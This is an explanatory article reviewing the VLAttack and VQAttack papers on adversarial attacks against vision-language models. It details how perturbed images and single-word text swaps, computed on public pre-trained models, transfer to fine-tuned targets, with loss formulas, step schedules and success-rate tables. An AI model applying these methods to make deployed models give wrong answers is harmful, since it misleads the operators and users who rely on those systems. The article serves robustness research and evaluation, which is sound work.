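# VLAttack and VQAttack: Jinghui Chen's joint work on adversarial attacks against vision-language models

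## Background: pre-trained vision-language models and attacks that transfer between models

VLAttack and VQAttack are methods for making vision-language models give wrong answers. A vision-language model takes an image and a text and produces an answer, a label, a caption or a location in the image. Both methods make small changes to the image and its accompanying text. The attacker works out these changes on a public model, then uses them against another model whose parameters the attacker cannot see. Yin, Ye and colleagues introduced VLAttack at NeurIPS 2023, and much the same group introduced VQAttack at AAAI 2024.

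Ziyi Yin is the first author of both papers, and Fenglong Ma is the corresponding author. Penn State lists Jinghui Chen as an assistant professor with a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles. Chen is the seventh of nine authors on VLAttack and the sixth of eight on VQAttack. Neither paper lists individual contributions, so there is no basis for crediting Chen with a particular part of either method.

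### How the models work

The models in the two papers have up to four parts, including an image encoder, a text encoder and a multimodal encoder. The image encoder cuts the image into square patches, or runs it through a convolutional network, and produces a list of vectors that describe its contents. For example, an image of 384 by 384 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 gives 576 vectors. The text encoder also turns the words into a list of vectors. The multimodal encoder takes both lists and, in each layer, recomputes each vector from a weighted mix of the others, so the vector for "umbrella" in a question can draw on the patches that show an umbrella.

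The output layer then turns the result into an answer. In ViLT, one of the simplest of these models, this layer scores every answer on a fixed list, and the model picks the one with the highest score. OFA and UniTAB instead have a decoder, which generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They also write a location in the image as a sequence of four tokens, which give the corners of a box.

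| Model | Image encoder | Where image and text meet | Attacked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | one linear layer on image patches | 12-layer transformer | both papers |
| BLIP | 12-layer vision transformer | 12 layers | VLAttack |
| ALBEF | 12-layer vision transformer | 6 layers | VQAttack |
| TCL | same as ALBEF | same as ALBEF | VQAttack |
| VLMo (Base and Large) | one transformer layer (Base) | 12 layers (Base) or 24 (Large) | VQAttack |
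| UniTAB | convolutional network | 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers | VLAttack |
| OFA | similar to UniTAB | encoder and decoder | VLAttack |
| CLIP | vision transformer or convolutional network | no multimodal encoder | VLAttack (images only) |

All eight models date from 2021 and 2022 and are small by 2026 standards. VLMo-Base has 175 million parameters and VLMo-Large has 562 million, while current multimodal large language models have billions.

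Vision-language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the developers train the whole model on a large public collection of images with captions, then publish its parameters. A common pre-training task is masked language modelling, in which the model recovers a hidden word of the caption from the image and the remaining words. In fine-tuning, someone trains the published model further on data for one task, such as visual question answering (VQA), which means answering a written question about an image. Models like ViLT get a new output layer for fine-tuning because choosing among answers is a different task from filling in a hidden word, while OFA and UniTAB keep the same structure. Fine-tuning changes the published parameters throughout the model, not only in the last layer.

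### Adversarial examples and the problem both papers pose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For a classifier, *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) requires that the highest-scoring class is no longer the true one and that the distance between the changed and original inputs stays below a limit. The first work on adversarial examples, from 2013, dealt with image classifiers. By 2018 researchers had also found them in speech recognition, machine translation, image captioning and VQA, according to the survey of earlier work in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018).

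With two inputs there are two limits. Write F for the public pre-trained model, S for the target model, I and T for the original image and text, and y for the correct answer. The attacker uses F to look for a changed image I′ and a changed text T′ that

maximise 1{S(I′, T′) ≠ y}

subject to ‖I′ − I‖∞ < σᵢ and cos(U(T′), U(T)) > σₛ.

The expression in the first line equals 1 if the target model answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. In the second line, ‖I′ − I‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and σᵢ is the limit on that change. U is the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors measures how similar the sentences are, and it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. VQAttack has the same two limits but defines a wrong answer slightly more strictly. Several people may have answered the same question differently,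 so the target model's answer must fall outside the whole set of correct answers.

Both papers set the image perturbation limit σᵢ to 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range, and σₛ to 0.95. VLAttack lowers σᵢ to 4/255 when the task is to draw a box around an object. It also allows only one word to change, which is still a substantial change because questions in VQAv2, the main VQA dataset in both papers, average 6.21 words.

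These limits are proxies for whether a person who saw the changed image and text would still give the original answer, which is harder to measure. The pixel budget is a fairly good proxy. Sentence similarity is a weaker one, because swapping "left" for "right" may leave the two sentences close together as vectors but still change the correct answer.

The expression the attacker wants to maximise jumps between 0 and 1, so it doesn't show which way to change a pixel value. Attacks therefore replace it with a smooth loss, as Chen and Gu explain in *RayS* (2020). The standard way to optimise such a loss under a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value slightly would help the attack. It then moves every value one fixed step in the helpful direction and clips any value that has left the permitted range.

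With a budget of 16/255, a pixel value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 can move anywhere between 104 and 136. VLAttack uses a step of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 2.55 here. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, six steps bring the value to 135.3. A seventh would bring it to 137.85, which is over the limit, so PGD clips it to 136. Without clipping, VLAttack's 40 steps could move the value by 102. The attack changes every colour value of every pixel at once, several hundred thousand values in a 384 by 384 image, and its strength comes from their combined effect. In practice, PGD starts from a little random noise, and a second clip keeps each value between 0 and 255.

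### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has the fine-tuned model's parameters can run PGD on it directly. Most attacks on vision-language models before 2023 used this white-box setting, which Yin and colleagues considered unrealistic. In their black-box setting, a company downloads a public model, fine-tunes it on private data and deploys it. The attacker can download the same public model but has no access to the fine-tuned one.

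An attacker without access to the target model's gradients has two options. One is to send the model many slightly different queries and estimate the gradient from the changes in its output. In its simplest form, this takes hundreds of thousands of queries for a single colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, according to Chen and colleagues, and an operator can prevent it by limiting queries. The other option is transfer, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on an available model and hopes that it also works on the target. Transfer needs no queries, but in 2018 Chen and colleagues described its success rates as relatively low and the changes it required as large. VLAttack combines transfer with queries to the target model, while VQAttack uses transfer alone.

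There is reason to expect attacks to transfer better from a public pre-trained model to a fine-tuned version of it than between separately trained classifiers. Fine-tuning starts from the public model's parameters, so an image that badly distorts the public model's internal vectors may well distort those of the fine-tuned model too. How much fine-tuning weakens this effect has to be determined by experiment. VLAttack also depends on the two models having similar structures, which its paper lists as a limitation.

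Chen had worked on attacks before, and much of that work was on query-based ones. The Frank-Wolfe paper offers an alternative to PGD that never leaves the permitted range, in white-box and query-based versions. RayS needs only the label that the target model predicts. Chen and Gu used it to show that PGD had overstated the accuracy of some defended models under attack by as much as 28 percentage points. *LeapAttack* (2022) and *PAT* (2023), both by Muchao Ye, Chen and colleagues, applied this label-only setting to text by replacing words with synonyms. Ye, Ting Wang and Ma worked on both papers and are also co-authors of VLAttack and VQAttack.

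### Earlier attacks on images, text and both

Most attacks on image classifiers lower the score of the correct class. This approach does not work here because the public model usually lacks the target model's output layer, and so has no score for the answer. Yin and colleagues therefore used three baseline methods that distort features instead of the output. Features are the vectors or grids of numbers that a network computes before it produces an answer.

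Ganeshan and colleagues made the case for attacking a network's features rather than only its label. When they reconstructed images from the features of a network under a PGD attack, the results closely resembled the originals, even though the network's final label was wrong. The attack had left most of the information intact, and a different task could still use it. Their feature disruptive attack (FDA) works through the network's layers, weakening the features that were stronger than average on the original image and strengthening the others. On the classifier ResNet-152, FDA moved the features just before the output layer to a cosine distance of 0.81 from the originals, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for three variants of PGD. On another classifier, Inception-V3, its advantage was small (0.55 against at most 0.51).

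Dispersion reduction (DR), from *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), is simpler. It lowers the standard deviation of the features at a single intermediate layer. This makes the features more uniform, so whatever stood out in the image stands out less. The third baseline, SSP, by Naseer and colleagues (2020), pushes the features of the changed image away from those of the original. All three change only the image and don't use the text.

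Gradients are less directly useful for attacking text, because words can't be changed by small amounts. BERT-Attack, which Li and colleagues published in 2020, uses BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words, to generate words that fit the context at each position in the sentence. It then tries these words on the target model until the output changes. VLAttack uses BERT-Attack unchanged, and VQAttack uses its method of finding candidate words.

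The closest predecessor is Co-Attack, which changes both the image and the text. In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) first compared attacks on one input with attacks on both. They tested ALBEF on image-to-text retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for an image, with an image budget of 2/255 and one changed word. Judged by the top-ranked caption on the Flickr30K dataset, changing only the text succeeded in 7.7% of cases, changing only the image in 60.0%, and changing both in 65.7%.

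The gain from the second input is modest. Zhang and colleagues explained that two changes chosen independently can push the model's internal vectors in opposing directions and partly cancel out. In one of their examples, the changed image fooled ALBEF by itself but not when paired with a changed sentence. Co-Attack therefore makes the changes in order, starting with the text because words are harder to optimise. It picks the word with BERT-Attack, then runs PGD on the image with the new sentence in place. In models with a multimodal encoder, such as ALBEF and TCL, the loss pushes the combined vectors away from those of the original pair. CLIP has no combined vectors, so the loss pushes the image's vector away from that of the changed text. Co-Attack raised the success rate on ALBEF from 65.7% to 70.6%, and on CLIP from 64.0% to 73.8%.

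These are white-box results, and they say little about transfer. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) has the relevant test, again on image-to-text retrieval, with Co-Attack computed on ALBEF and then used against other models:

| Inputs changed | ALBEF itself | TCL | CLIP (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 9.18% | 9.38% | 20.98% |
| Image only | 75.50% | 4.64% | 7.24% |
| Both | 77.16% | 15.21% | 23.60% |

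The changed image accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect on ALBEF but has almost no effect on TCL, even though the two models have the same architecture. The changed word has little effect on either model, but it is no less effective on TCL than on ALBEF. The small effect that transferred to TCL therefore came mostly from the text, the input an attacker has the least room to change. However, ALBEF and TCL were pre-trained differently, whereas the main VLAttack experiments target a model fine-tuned from the same one the attacker uses to compute the changes.

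## VLAttack: separate attacks on image and text, then a joint search

VLAttack attacks the image first, then the text, and finally both together. After each attempt, it sends the result to the target model and stops as soon as the answer changes. Yin and colleagues begin with the image because pixel values, unlike words, can change by small amounts. They attack each input separately before attacking both to avoid unnecessary changes.

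### The block-wise similarity attack on the image

The image attack is called the block-wise similarity attack (BSA). It runs the original image and the changed one through the public pre-trained model and compares the internal vectors after every layer. Its loss is

L(I′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(aᵢⱼ(I), aᵢⱼ(I′)) + Σₖ Σₜ cos(bₖₜ(I, T), bₖₜ(I′, T))

where aᵢⱼ is the j-th vector after layer i of the image encoder, and bₖₜ is the t-th image vector after layer k of the multimodal encoder. If the image encoder is a convolutional network, each position in its grid of features supplies one vector. PGD changes the image so as to lower this sum, which turns the vectors away from their original directions. For an image cut into 576 patches, the 12 layers of BLIP's image encoder alone contribute 6,912 cosines, all with the same weight.

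The random noise at the start of PGD is essential here. Without it, the two images are identical and every cosine equals 1, its maximum, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot update the image.

The loss doesn't use an answer, so the attacker needs only the original input and the public model, and can use the same loss whether the target model answers questions, draws boxes or writes captions. The drawback is that BSA distorts the features as much as the budget allows without aiming at any particular error, so the target model's answer may not change.

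FDA, DR and SSP don't need labels either, but unlike them, BSA also uses the text, because the multimodal part of its loss depends on both the image and the question. BadEncoder, an earlier method with a similar cosine loss, uses only the encoder's final output. Yin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changes this output considerably, so an attack works better if it disturbs every layer. They chose cosine similarity because transformer layers also compare vectors by inner products.

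In one example, the distortion carried over to a fine-tuned ViLT, whose attention moved from a jacket in the original image to the background in the changed one.

### The text attack

BSA first runs for 20 steps, and VLAttack then sends the changed image to the target model with the original question. If the answer stays the same, VLAttack restores the original image and attacks the text instead, so success at this stage requires changing only one word.

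VLAttack uses BERT-Attack to generate replacement words, discards any resulting sentence whose similarity to the original is below 0.95, and tries the others on the target model one at a time. In an example from the paper, replacing "kid" with "child" had no effect, but replacing "small" with "cute" changed the answer. The sentence with "cute" passed the similarity limit even though the word is not a synonym of "small", and in a picture of several children the two words could refer to different ones.

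If no sentence succeeds, VLAttack keeps the whole list for the joint search.

### The iterative cross-search

The joint search, which Yin and colleagues call the iterative cross-search attack (ICSA), ranks the candidate sentences by their similarity to the original and starts with the closest. It then divides the remaining image steps equally among them. With N steps in total, Nₛ of them already used and C candidate sentences, the search tries

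K = min(C, N − Nₛ) sentences, with ⌊(N − Nₛ)/K⌋ image steps for each.

The paper's example is a question about what material a table is made of. The first image attack used 20 of the 40 total steps, and three candidate sentences share the other 20. Each gets six, with two left unused because of rounding. The closest candidate is "What material is the table make of?" and the next closest is "What materials is the table made of?" Both are ungrammatical, but a person would still understand them as the original question.

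For each sentence, VLAttack queries the target model with the current image, runs BSA for six more steps with that sentence in place, and queries again:

| Query in the joint search | Question | BSA steps on the image so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | closest candidate | 20 |
| 2 | closest candidate | 26 |
| 3 | next candidate | 26 |
| 4 | next candidate | 32 |
| 5 | last candidate | 32 |
| 6 | last candidate | 38 |

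VLAttack keeps its changes to the image when it moves on to another sentence. During these steps, the multimodal part of the loss compares the original image and question with the changed pair, so VLAttack fits the image to the new wording. Co-Attack also fits the image to a changed sentence, but only to one. If no candidate sentence passes the similarity limit, VLAttack spends the remaining 20 steps on the image alone.

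An attack that goes through all these stages makes one query for the image, C for the sentences and 2K in the joint search. That is ten queries in the table example and 61 with 20 candidates, not counting any that BERT-Attack needs to choose which word to replace. Attacks that estimate gradients from queries need far more. Yin and colleagues don't report how many queries their attacks took.

### Success rates

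The experiments used 5,000 inputs per dataset, all of which the fine-tuned model had answered correctly. The image budget was 16/255, or 4/255 when the task was drawing boxes. Both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models were publicly available, so the experiments simulated a private fine-tuned model by withholding its parameters from the attack.

Besides VQA, the tasks included NLVR2, in which the model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of images, and SNLI-VE, in which it decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. In RefCOCO the model draws a box around the object that a phrase describes. These are the attack success rates for nine of the 13 combinations of model and dataset:

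| Model and dataset | Best earlier method | BSA alone | BERT-Attack alone | VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 50.36% (SSP) | 65.20% | 17.24% | 78.05% |
| ViLT, NLVR2 | 42.04% (Co-Attack) | 52.17% | 32.18% | 66.65% |
| BLIP, VQAv2 | 21.04% (BERT-Attack) | 25.04% | 21.04% | 48.78% |
| BLIP, NLVR2 | 33.08% (BERT-Attack) | 27.16% | 33.08% | 52.66% |
| UniTAB, VQAv2 | 41.80% (FDA) | 48.40% | 14.20% | 62.20% |
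| UniTAB, RefCOCO | 75.24% (FDA) | 89.70% | 13.68% | 93.52% |
| OFA, VQAv2 | 51.16% (Co-Attack) | 54.05% | 10.22% | 78.82% |
| OFA, SNLI-VE | 20.90% (FDA) | 29.19% | 10.51% | 41.78% |
| OFA, RefCOCO | 32.04% (Co-Attack) | 40.82% | 13.15% | 56.62% |

VLAttack had the highest success rate in all 13, and it leads by a wide margin on every model. But the average leads over the best earlier method that Yin and colleagues state in their text do not match their results. They state 29.61 percentage points for ViLT and 30.84 for OFA, while the results give 26.15 and 25.21. The differences are smaller for BLIP (24.20 stated, 23.66 in the results) and UniTAB (16.48 stated, 18.21 in the results). The stated figure for ViLT equals the lead over SSP alone, and the one for OFA equals the lead over FDA alone, although Co-Attack did better than either on some datasets.

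Success rates varied at least as much between models as between attacks. BSA alone changed 65% of ViLT's answers on VQAv2 but only 25% of BLIP's, and Yin and colleagues don't explain the gap. UniTAB and OFA have similar structures, yet on RefCOCO VLAttack succeeded against UniTAB in 94% of cases and against OFA in 57%. Yin and colleagues note that the two models differ mainly in their training. UniTAB's pre-training focused on matching words to boxes, a task close to RefCOCO's, so fine-tuning may have altered its features less.

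The high rates for drawing boxes also reflect how the experiment defines an error. A box counts as wrong if its overlap with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is 0.5 or less. In the examples, the wrong boxes were often stretched or deformed versions of the right ones, so a 94% success rate doesn't mean UniTAB usually picked out a different object.

### How much comes from querying the target

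VLAttack beats the image-only methods partly because it gets more tries. SSP, FDA and DR each produce one changed image. If VLAttack's changed image fails, it can still succeed by changing the text or by combining image and text changes. Its second stage is BERT-Attack, the best earlier method on both BLIP datasets, so VLAttack should never do noticeably worse than BERT-Attack.

BSA alone is a fairer comparison with the image-only methods because, like them, it makes a single attempt. Its average lead over the best of them is 15.9 points on ViLT, 15.1 on BLIP, 12.1 on UniTAB and 14.1 on OFA. The new loss therefore helps in these experiments, but the gain is roughly half to two thirds of the headline margins.

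Assuming that BSA and BERT-Attack succeed independently of each other gives a rough estimate of how much the separate text attack and the joint search each add. On ViLT and VQAv2, at least one of the two would succeed in 1 − (1 − 0.652)(1 − 0.1724) = 71.2% of cases. VLAttack reached 78.05%, so about 6 points of its 12.9-point lead over BSA would come from the text attack and 7 from the joint search. For OFA on VQAv2, the same calculation gives 58.7%, against 78.82% for VLAttack, so the joint search would add about 20 points. For BLIP on NLVR2, it gives 51.3% against 52.66%, so the joint search would add only about 1 point.

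These estimates probably overstate the success of the separate attempts, because an input vulnerable to one attack is likely to be vulnerable to the other. For ViLT on NLVR2, the estimate is 67.6%, slightly more than the full method achieved. The joint search probably contributes somewhat more than the estimates suggest.

The joint search also adds queries. To test whether its image updates matter, Yin and colleagues replaced the search with a simpler procedure that pairs the same changed image with each candidate sentence. This did better than the separate attacks but worse than VLAttack, so both the additional attempts and the image updates help. However, the two procedures don't make the same number of queries, since the joint search makes two for each sentence it tries.

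A second experiment varied how many of the 40 image steps come before the joint search. The success rate was highest with five and fell gradually as the number grew. Starting the joint search after five steps instead of 20 gives it more image steps, but also lets it try up to 35 sentences instead of 20, and so make up to 70 queries instead of 40. Yin and colleagues chose 20 because starting earlier would have changed the text more often.

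Other work also suggests that feedback helps. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback-based Modal Mutual Search for Attacking Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, computed attacks on ALBEF and tested them on TCL for up to ten rounds, revising the ones that failed. On the task of finding the right caption, their attacks succeeded 67.97% of the time, compared with 45.42% for the set-level guidance attack, which makes one attempt. They also changed the loss, so the whole difference can't be attributed to feedback. But the success rate kept rising with more rounds of the same procedure until about the eighth. A version that used only whether the attack had worked, and not how TCL ranked the captions, still reached 65.23%. Ding and colleagues describe their method as the first to use feedback from the target model in this way and list VLAttack among the white-box attacks, although VLAttack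 had queried its target a year earlier.

The strength of the baselines matters too. In the VQAttack paper, Yin and colleagues again used the public version of ViLT to attack a fine-tuned ViLT on VQAv2. SSP's success rate was 61.36%, compared with 50.36% in the VLAttack paper, and Co-Attack's was 50.12%, compared with 35.13%. The rates were higher even though the VQAttack experiments had a stricter definition of a wrong answer and included only questions that all five target models had answered correctly, both of which should have lowered them.

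A likely reason for the increase is DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image during the attack. The VQAttack experiments applied it to every method. In the VLAttack experiments, DIM raised BSA only from 65.20% to 65.94%. If both methods had used it, BSA's lead over SSP on ViLT might have been nearer 5 points than 15, though this is only an indication because the samples differ. In the same later experiment, VQAttack reached 79.00% without querying the target model.

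### Human ratings of the answers

Yin and colleagues also asked people whether the answers were actually wrong. They drew 650 random examples from the attacks on ViLT and showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the original image and question together with the model's answer after the attack. Three workers rated each example, and the majority decided:

| Rating | After SSP | After VLAttack |
|---|---|---|
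| Definitely correct | 413 | 307 |
| Not sure | 58 | 56 |
| Definitely wrong | 179 | 287 |

By this measure VLAttack succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with 78% by the automatic measure. The raters called 287 of the 650 answers definitely wrong and accepted more answers than they rejected. At a success rate of 78%, about 507 answers would have differed from the original. The automatic measure compares each answer with a single correct one, so if the correct answer is "sofa", it counts "couch" as a successful attack.

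SSP's rate falls in about the same proportion, from 50% to 28%, so VLAttack's lead shrinks from 28 points to 17. The 44% figure is the better estimate of how often an operator's users would get a wrong answer.

The raters saw the original image and question, not the changed ones, so the study doesn't establish whether people would notice the changes or whether a changed question still means the same thing. When the attack changes "small" to "cute", for example, the model may answer the new question correctly and still be counted as fooled.

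### Image-only tasks and the two encoders

Captioning and image classification use a fixed text prompt, so Yin and colleagues tested only BSA on these tasks. They measured OFA's captions on the MSCOCO dataset with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches ones written by people. BSA lowered the score from 145.43 to 2.16, while SSP, the best earlier method, lowered it to 23.54. One attacked picture of a horse got a caption about a person. Some captions contained broken characters or incomplete sentences, which a user would notice at once, so the low CIDEr score reflects obvious failures as well as plausible false descriptions. When OFA classified ImageNet pictures, BSA succeeded in 41.35% of cases and SSP in 19.44%.

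The results for CLIP depend heavily on the image encoder. Yin and colleagues added an output layer to CLIP's image encoder and fine-tuned it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. With a ResNet, a convolutional network, BSA succeeded in 84.98% of cases and SSP in 84.26%. With a vision transformer, BSA succeeded in only 15.74%, although this was more than twice SSP's 6.36%. Sharing a pre-trained model with the target therefore doesn't guarantee a high success rate. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two encoders.

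Using both encoders in the loss generally worked better than using either alone. Using only the image encoder worked especially poorly on ViLT with NLVR2, which makes sense because ViLT's image encoder is a single linear layer and nearly all of the model's processing happens in the multimodal encoder. The choice of optimiser mattered little on ViLT with VQAv2, where replacing plain PGD with a momentum version raised VLAttack's success rate from 78.05% to 78.77%.

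### Stated limits and the "blind spot"

Yin and colleagues name two limitations of VLAttack. It has no new method for attacking text, so it does not improve on BERT-Attack for tasks that take only text, such as generating an image from a description. It also assumes that the source and target models have similar structures. In their conference slides, Yin and colleagues again left transfer between different models to future work.

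Gaps in the released code also make the results harder to check. Yin and colleagues announced code for attacking BLIP and CLIP in their repository and promised more for other models. That release did not cover ViLT, UniTAB or OFA, which account for 11 of the 13 main comparisons.

They conclude that VLAttack reveals "a blind spot in the deployment of pre-trained VL models". BSA used on its own is the best evidence for this, since it needs no queries that an operator could limit. By the automatic measure, it changed about half or more of the correct outputs of the fine-tuned ViLT and UniTAB models without using their parameters, so keeping those parameters private would have given operators little protection. The evidence is weaker for BLIP and for CLIP with a vision transformer, where BSA succeeded in 16% to 27% of cases.

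## VQAttack: attacking question answering without querying the target

VQAttack computes one changed image and one changed question on a public pre-trained model (the source model), without querying the target model. The attacker then gets a single attempt, whereas VLAttack can stop as soon as the target's answer changes, or try another sentence if it doesn't. Yin and colleagues also tested VQAttack on targets with a different architecture from the source model, which they had left to future work in VLAttack. But VQAttack handles only one task, visual question answering (VQA).

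VQAttack begins by adding random noise to the image. It also removes common words such as "what", "is" and "the" from the question, leaving what Yin and colleagues call informative words, and uses BERT to list possible replacements for each. It then runs 20 iterations, each of which changes the image twice, first with a feature loss and then with a loss based on the correct answer. In some iterations, it changes the image a third time and then rewrites the question.

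### The masked-answer loss

The feature loss is close to VLAttack's block-wise similarity loss, but it also includes the multimodal encoder's vectors for the words of the question. Yin and colleagues expected the feature loss to be too weak when the source and target models differ a lot, so they added a loss that uses the correct answer.

The attack can't lower that answer's score directly because the source model doesn't compute one. ViLT and VLMo get a layer that chooses among 3,129 answers only during fine-tuning for VQA. ALBEF and TCL get a separate decoder at that stage, according to their papers, *Align before Fuse* (2021) and *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning* (2022).

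All five models do have an output layer for recovering hidden words, because masked language modelling was part of their pre-training. VQAttack turns the question into a task of this kind. GPT-4 first merges the question and the correct answer into a statement. For example, "What color is the fork?" and "silver" could become "The color of the fork is silver." The prompt requires the answer to appear in the statement and forbids any other output. VQAttack then hides the answer, leaving "The color of the fork is ___", and changes the image so that the source model is less likely to fill the blank with "silver". The loss is

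Lₐ(I′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(zᵢⱼ | Zᵢ, I′)

where Zᵢ is the statement for the i-th correct answer with that answer hidden, zᵢⱼ is the j-th token of the answer, and p is the probability that the source model gives it. If the probability of "silver" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its term falls from −0.22 to −1.61. When people have given several correct answers, the loss covers all of them, so replacing "silver" with another accepted answer doesn't count as progress.

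VQAttack hides the whole answer, which matters because a model can sometimes fill in a missing part of a word without using the image. *ViLT* (2021) gives the example of "giraffe", which the model's tokenizer splits into three pieces. If only the middle piece is missing, a model can work it out from the other two. Even with the whole answer hidden, a model can guess some answers from the wording alone, such as the colour of a banana, and changing the image has little effect on those answers.

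The fine-tuned target model answers questions rather than filling in blanks, so the masked-answer loss can only help if both tasks rely on similar features. They usually seemed to in the experiments. Yin and colleagues ran the image attack with and without this loss on six combinations of source model, target model and dataset, and the loss raised the success rate in five. In the sixth, an attack on ViLT with the TextVQA dataset, it lowered the rate slightly.

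Their appendix gives different source models for that result, ViLT in the text and VLMo-Base in the caption. VLMo-Base fits their explanation that the two models learned to recover hidden words differently. ViLT was trained on this task with image-text pairs throughout its pre-training, while VLMo-Base was trained first on images alone and then on text alone, as *VLMo* (2021) describes. But Yin and colleagues added the loss to help with dissimilar models, so the exception counts slightly against it.

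The loss also requires the attacker to know the correct answers, which VLAttack's image attack does not. In the experiments, the answers came from the datasets. Someone attacking a single picture can usually work out the answer by looking at it, but attacking thousands of pictures automatically would require labels or answers from another model.

### Updating the image and the question together

VQAttack doesn't change the question in every iteration. Yin and colleagues argue that frequent word changes make the gradients fluctuate, which harms the image attack, and that short questions have few words worth changing anyway. With M iterations in total and w informative words, VQAttack updates the question whenever the iteration number is a multiple of

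⌊M / (w + 1)⌋.

The question "What material is the table made of?" has three informative words: "material", "table" and "made". With 20 iterations, the formula gives 20/4 = 5, so the question changes at iterations 5, 10, 15 and 20. "What color is the fork?" has two informative words, which gives 6 after rounding down, so it changes at iterations 6, 12 and 18.

Because the rule adds 1 to w, a question with one informative word changes at iterations 10 and 20, not just in the last iteration. In the table example, VQAttack still chooses the final wording after the last image step, so the image is fitted to the previous version of the question.

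Each joint update starts with a third step on the image. The loss is the feature loss plus the similarity between the text encoder's vectors for the original and changed questions. The similarity term doesn't affect the image, because the text encoder doesn't process the image, but it does affect the choice of words.

To choose the words, VQAttack computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the vector E(t) that represents each informative word t. It adds the gradient to get a new vector:

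E(t′) = E(t) + ∇L(t).

This new vector rarely matches an actual word, so VQAttack ranks BERT's candidates by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the new one. It puts the best candidate into the question and keeps it if the new question's similarity to the original stays above 0.95. Otherwise it tries the next candidate. As printed, the formula adds the gradient, which would raise the loss the attack is meant to lower. The image formulas do the same, so this is probably a notation error.

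VQAttack can replace several words in one joint update, whereas VLAttack replaces only one. In one of the paper's examples, "color" becomes "colour" without changing the meaning. But like VLAttack, VQAttack relies only on the similarity limit to preserve meaning.

### Success rates across five models

The experiments used ViLT, ALBEF, TCL, VLMo-Base and VLMo-Large. Each was the source model for attacks on fine-tuned versions of the other four and, in a separate experiment, on a fine-tuned version of itself. Yin and colleagues report using 6,000 questions from VQAv2 and 1,000 from TextVQA, a dataset of questions about writing in images. All five fine-tuned models had answered these questions correctly. The image budget was again 16/255.

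These are the success rates on VQAv2, with the source models in the rows and the target models in the columns. The last column gives the average over the other four models and both datasets:

| Source | ViLT | ALBEF | TCL | VLMo-Base | VLMo-Large | Average on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 79.00% | 30.36% | 27.96% | 25.72% | 25.98%? | 22.49% |
| ALBEF | 21.60% | 75.16% | 61.32% | 42.32% | 25.98%? | 31.88% |
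| TCL | 21.80% | 58.42% | 76.46% | 47.48% | 30.46% | 34.23% |
| VLMo-Base | 18.70% | 48.06% | 43.62% | 75.04% | 30.82% | 29.33% |
| VLMo-Large | 13.08% | 37.48% | 32.96% | 33.78% | 61.60% | 25.51% |

The two figures with question marks may be the result of a copying error. The paper reports attacks on VLMo-Large by the same seven methods with ViLT and with ALBEF as the source, and six of the seven results are identical to two decimal places. Leaving out the doubtful figures changes the two averages by less than one point.

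The stated sample size of 6,000 questions also looks wrong. Every success rate for VQAv2 is a multiple of 0.02%, as it would be with 5,000 questions. With 6,000, a rate such as 30.36% is impossible. Perhaps 6,000 was the total for both datasets. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusions, and others could rerun the experiments using the code Yin and colleagues link to.

When the source and target models differed, VQAttack's success rate ranged from 61.32% for ALBEF against TCL on VQAv2 to 8.40% for ViLT against VLMo-Large on TextVQA. It beat every earlier method in all 40 combinations, but by widely varying margins. On VQAv2, it beat the next best method, SSP, by 26 points with ALBEF as the source and TCL as the target. With ViLT as the source, it led SSP by only 4 to 5 points on the three targets with reliable figures. In the 8.40% case, it beat Co-Attack by 0.8 points, or eight questions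 out of 1,000.

VQAttack takes 44 image steps for a question with three informative words, and the earlier image attacks and Co-Attack took 40, so the amount of computation doesn't explain these leads. But VQAttack uses the correct answers, which SSP does not, and it changes the text as well as the image.

BERT-Attack, which changes only the text, succeeded in at most 13.5% of cases against models other than the one it queried. It needs a model to query, so Yin and colleagues let it query the fine-tuned version of the source model, then sent the resulting questions to the target.

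### How much depends on shared structure

When the target was a fine-tuned version of the source model, VQAttack's success rate on VQAv2 ranged from 61.60% to 79.00% and averaged 73%. Against different models, it averaged 35%, excluding the two doubtful figures. Yin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models may be vulnerable because of the information they share with the public models they are based on.

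A fine-tuned model shares its architecture and starting parameters with its public version. ALBEF and TCL help separate the effects of the two, because they have the same architecture but were pre-trained differently. Attacks from one to the other succeeded in 58% to 61% of cases, about 15 to 17 points less than when each was attacked from its own public version. The perturbations therefore transferred fairly well without a shared pre-trained model. But the text and multimodal encoders of both models started from BERT's parameters, and their developers used the same image-text collections, so the high success rate can't be attributed to architecture alone.

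Sharing only a general design with the target didn't make the attack more successful. VLMo-Base and VLMo-Large have the same design but differ in the number of layers and the length of their vectors. Perturbations computed on VLMo-Large succeeded against VLMo-Base in 33.78% of cases and against ALBEF, which has a different design, in 37.48%. A difference in general robustness probably doesn't explain this, because ALBEF and VLMo-Base are about equally vulnerable to attacks computed on their own public versions.

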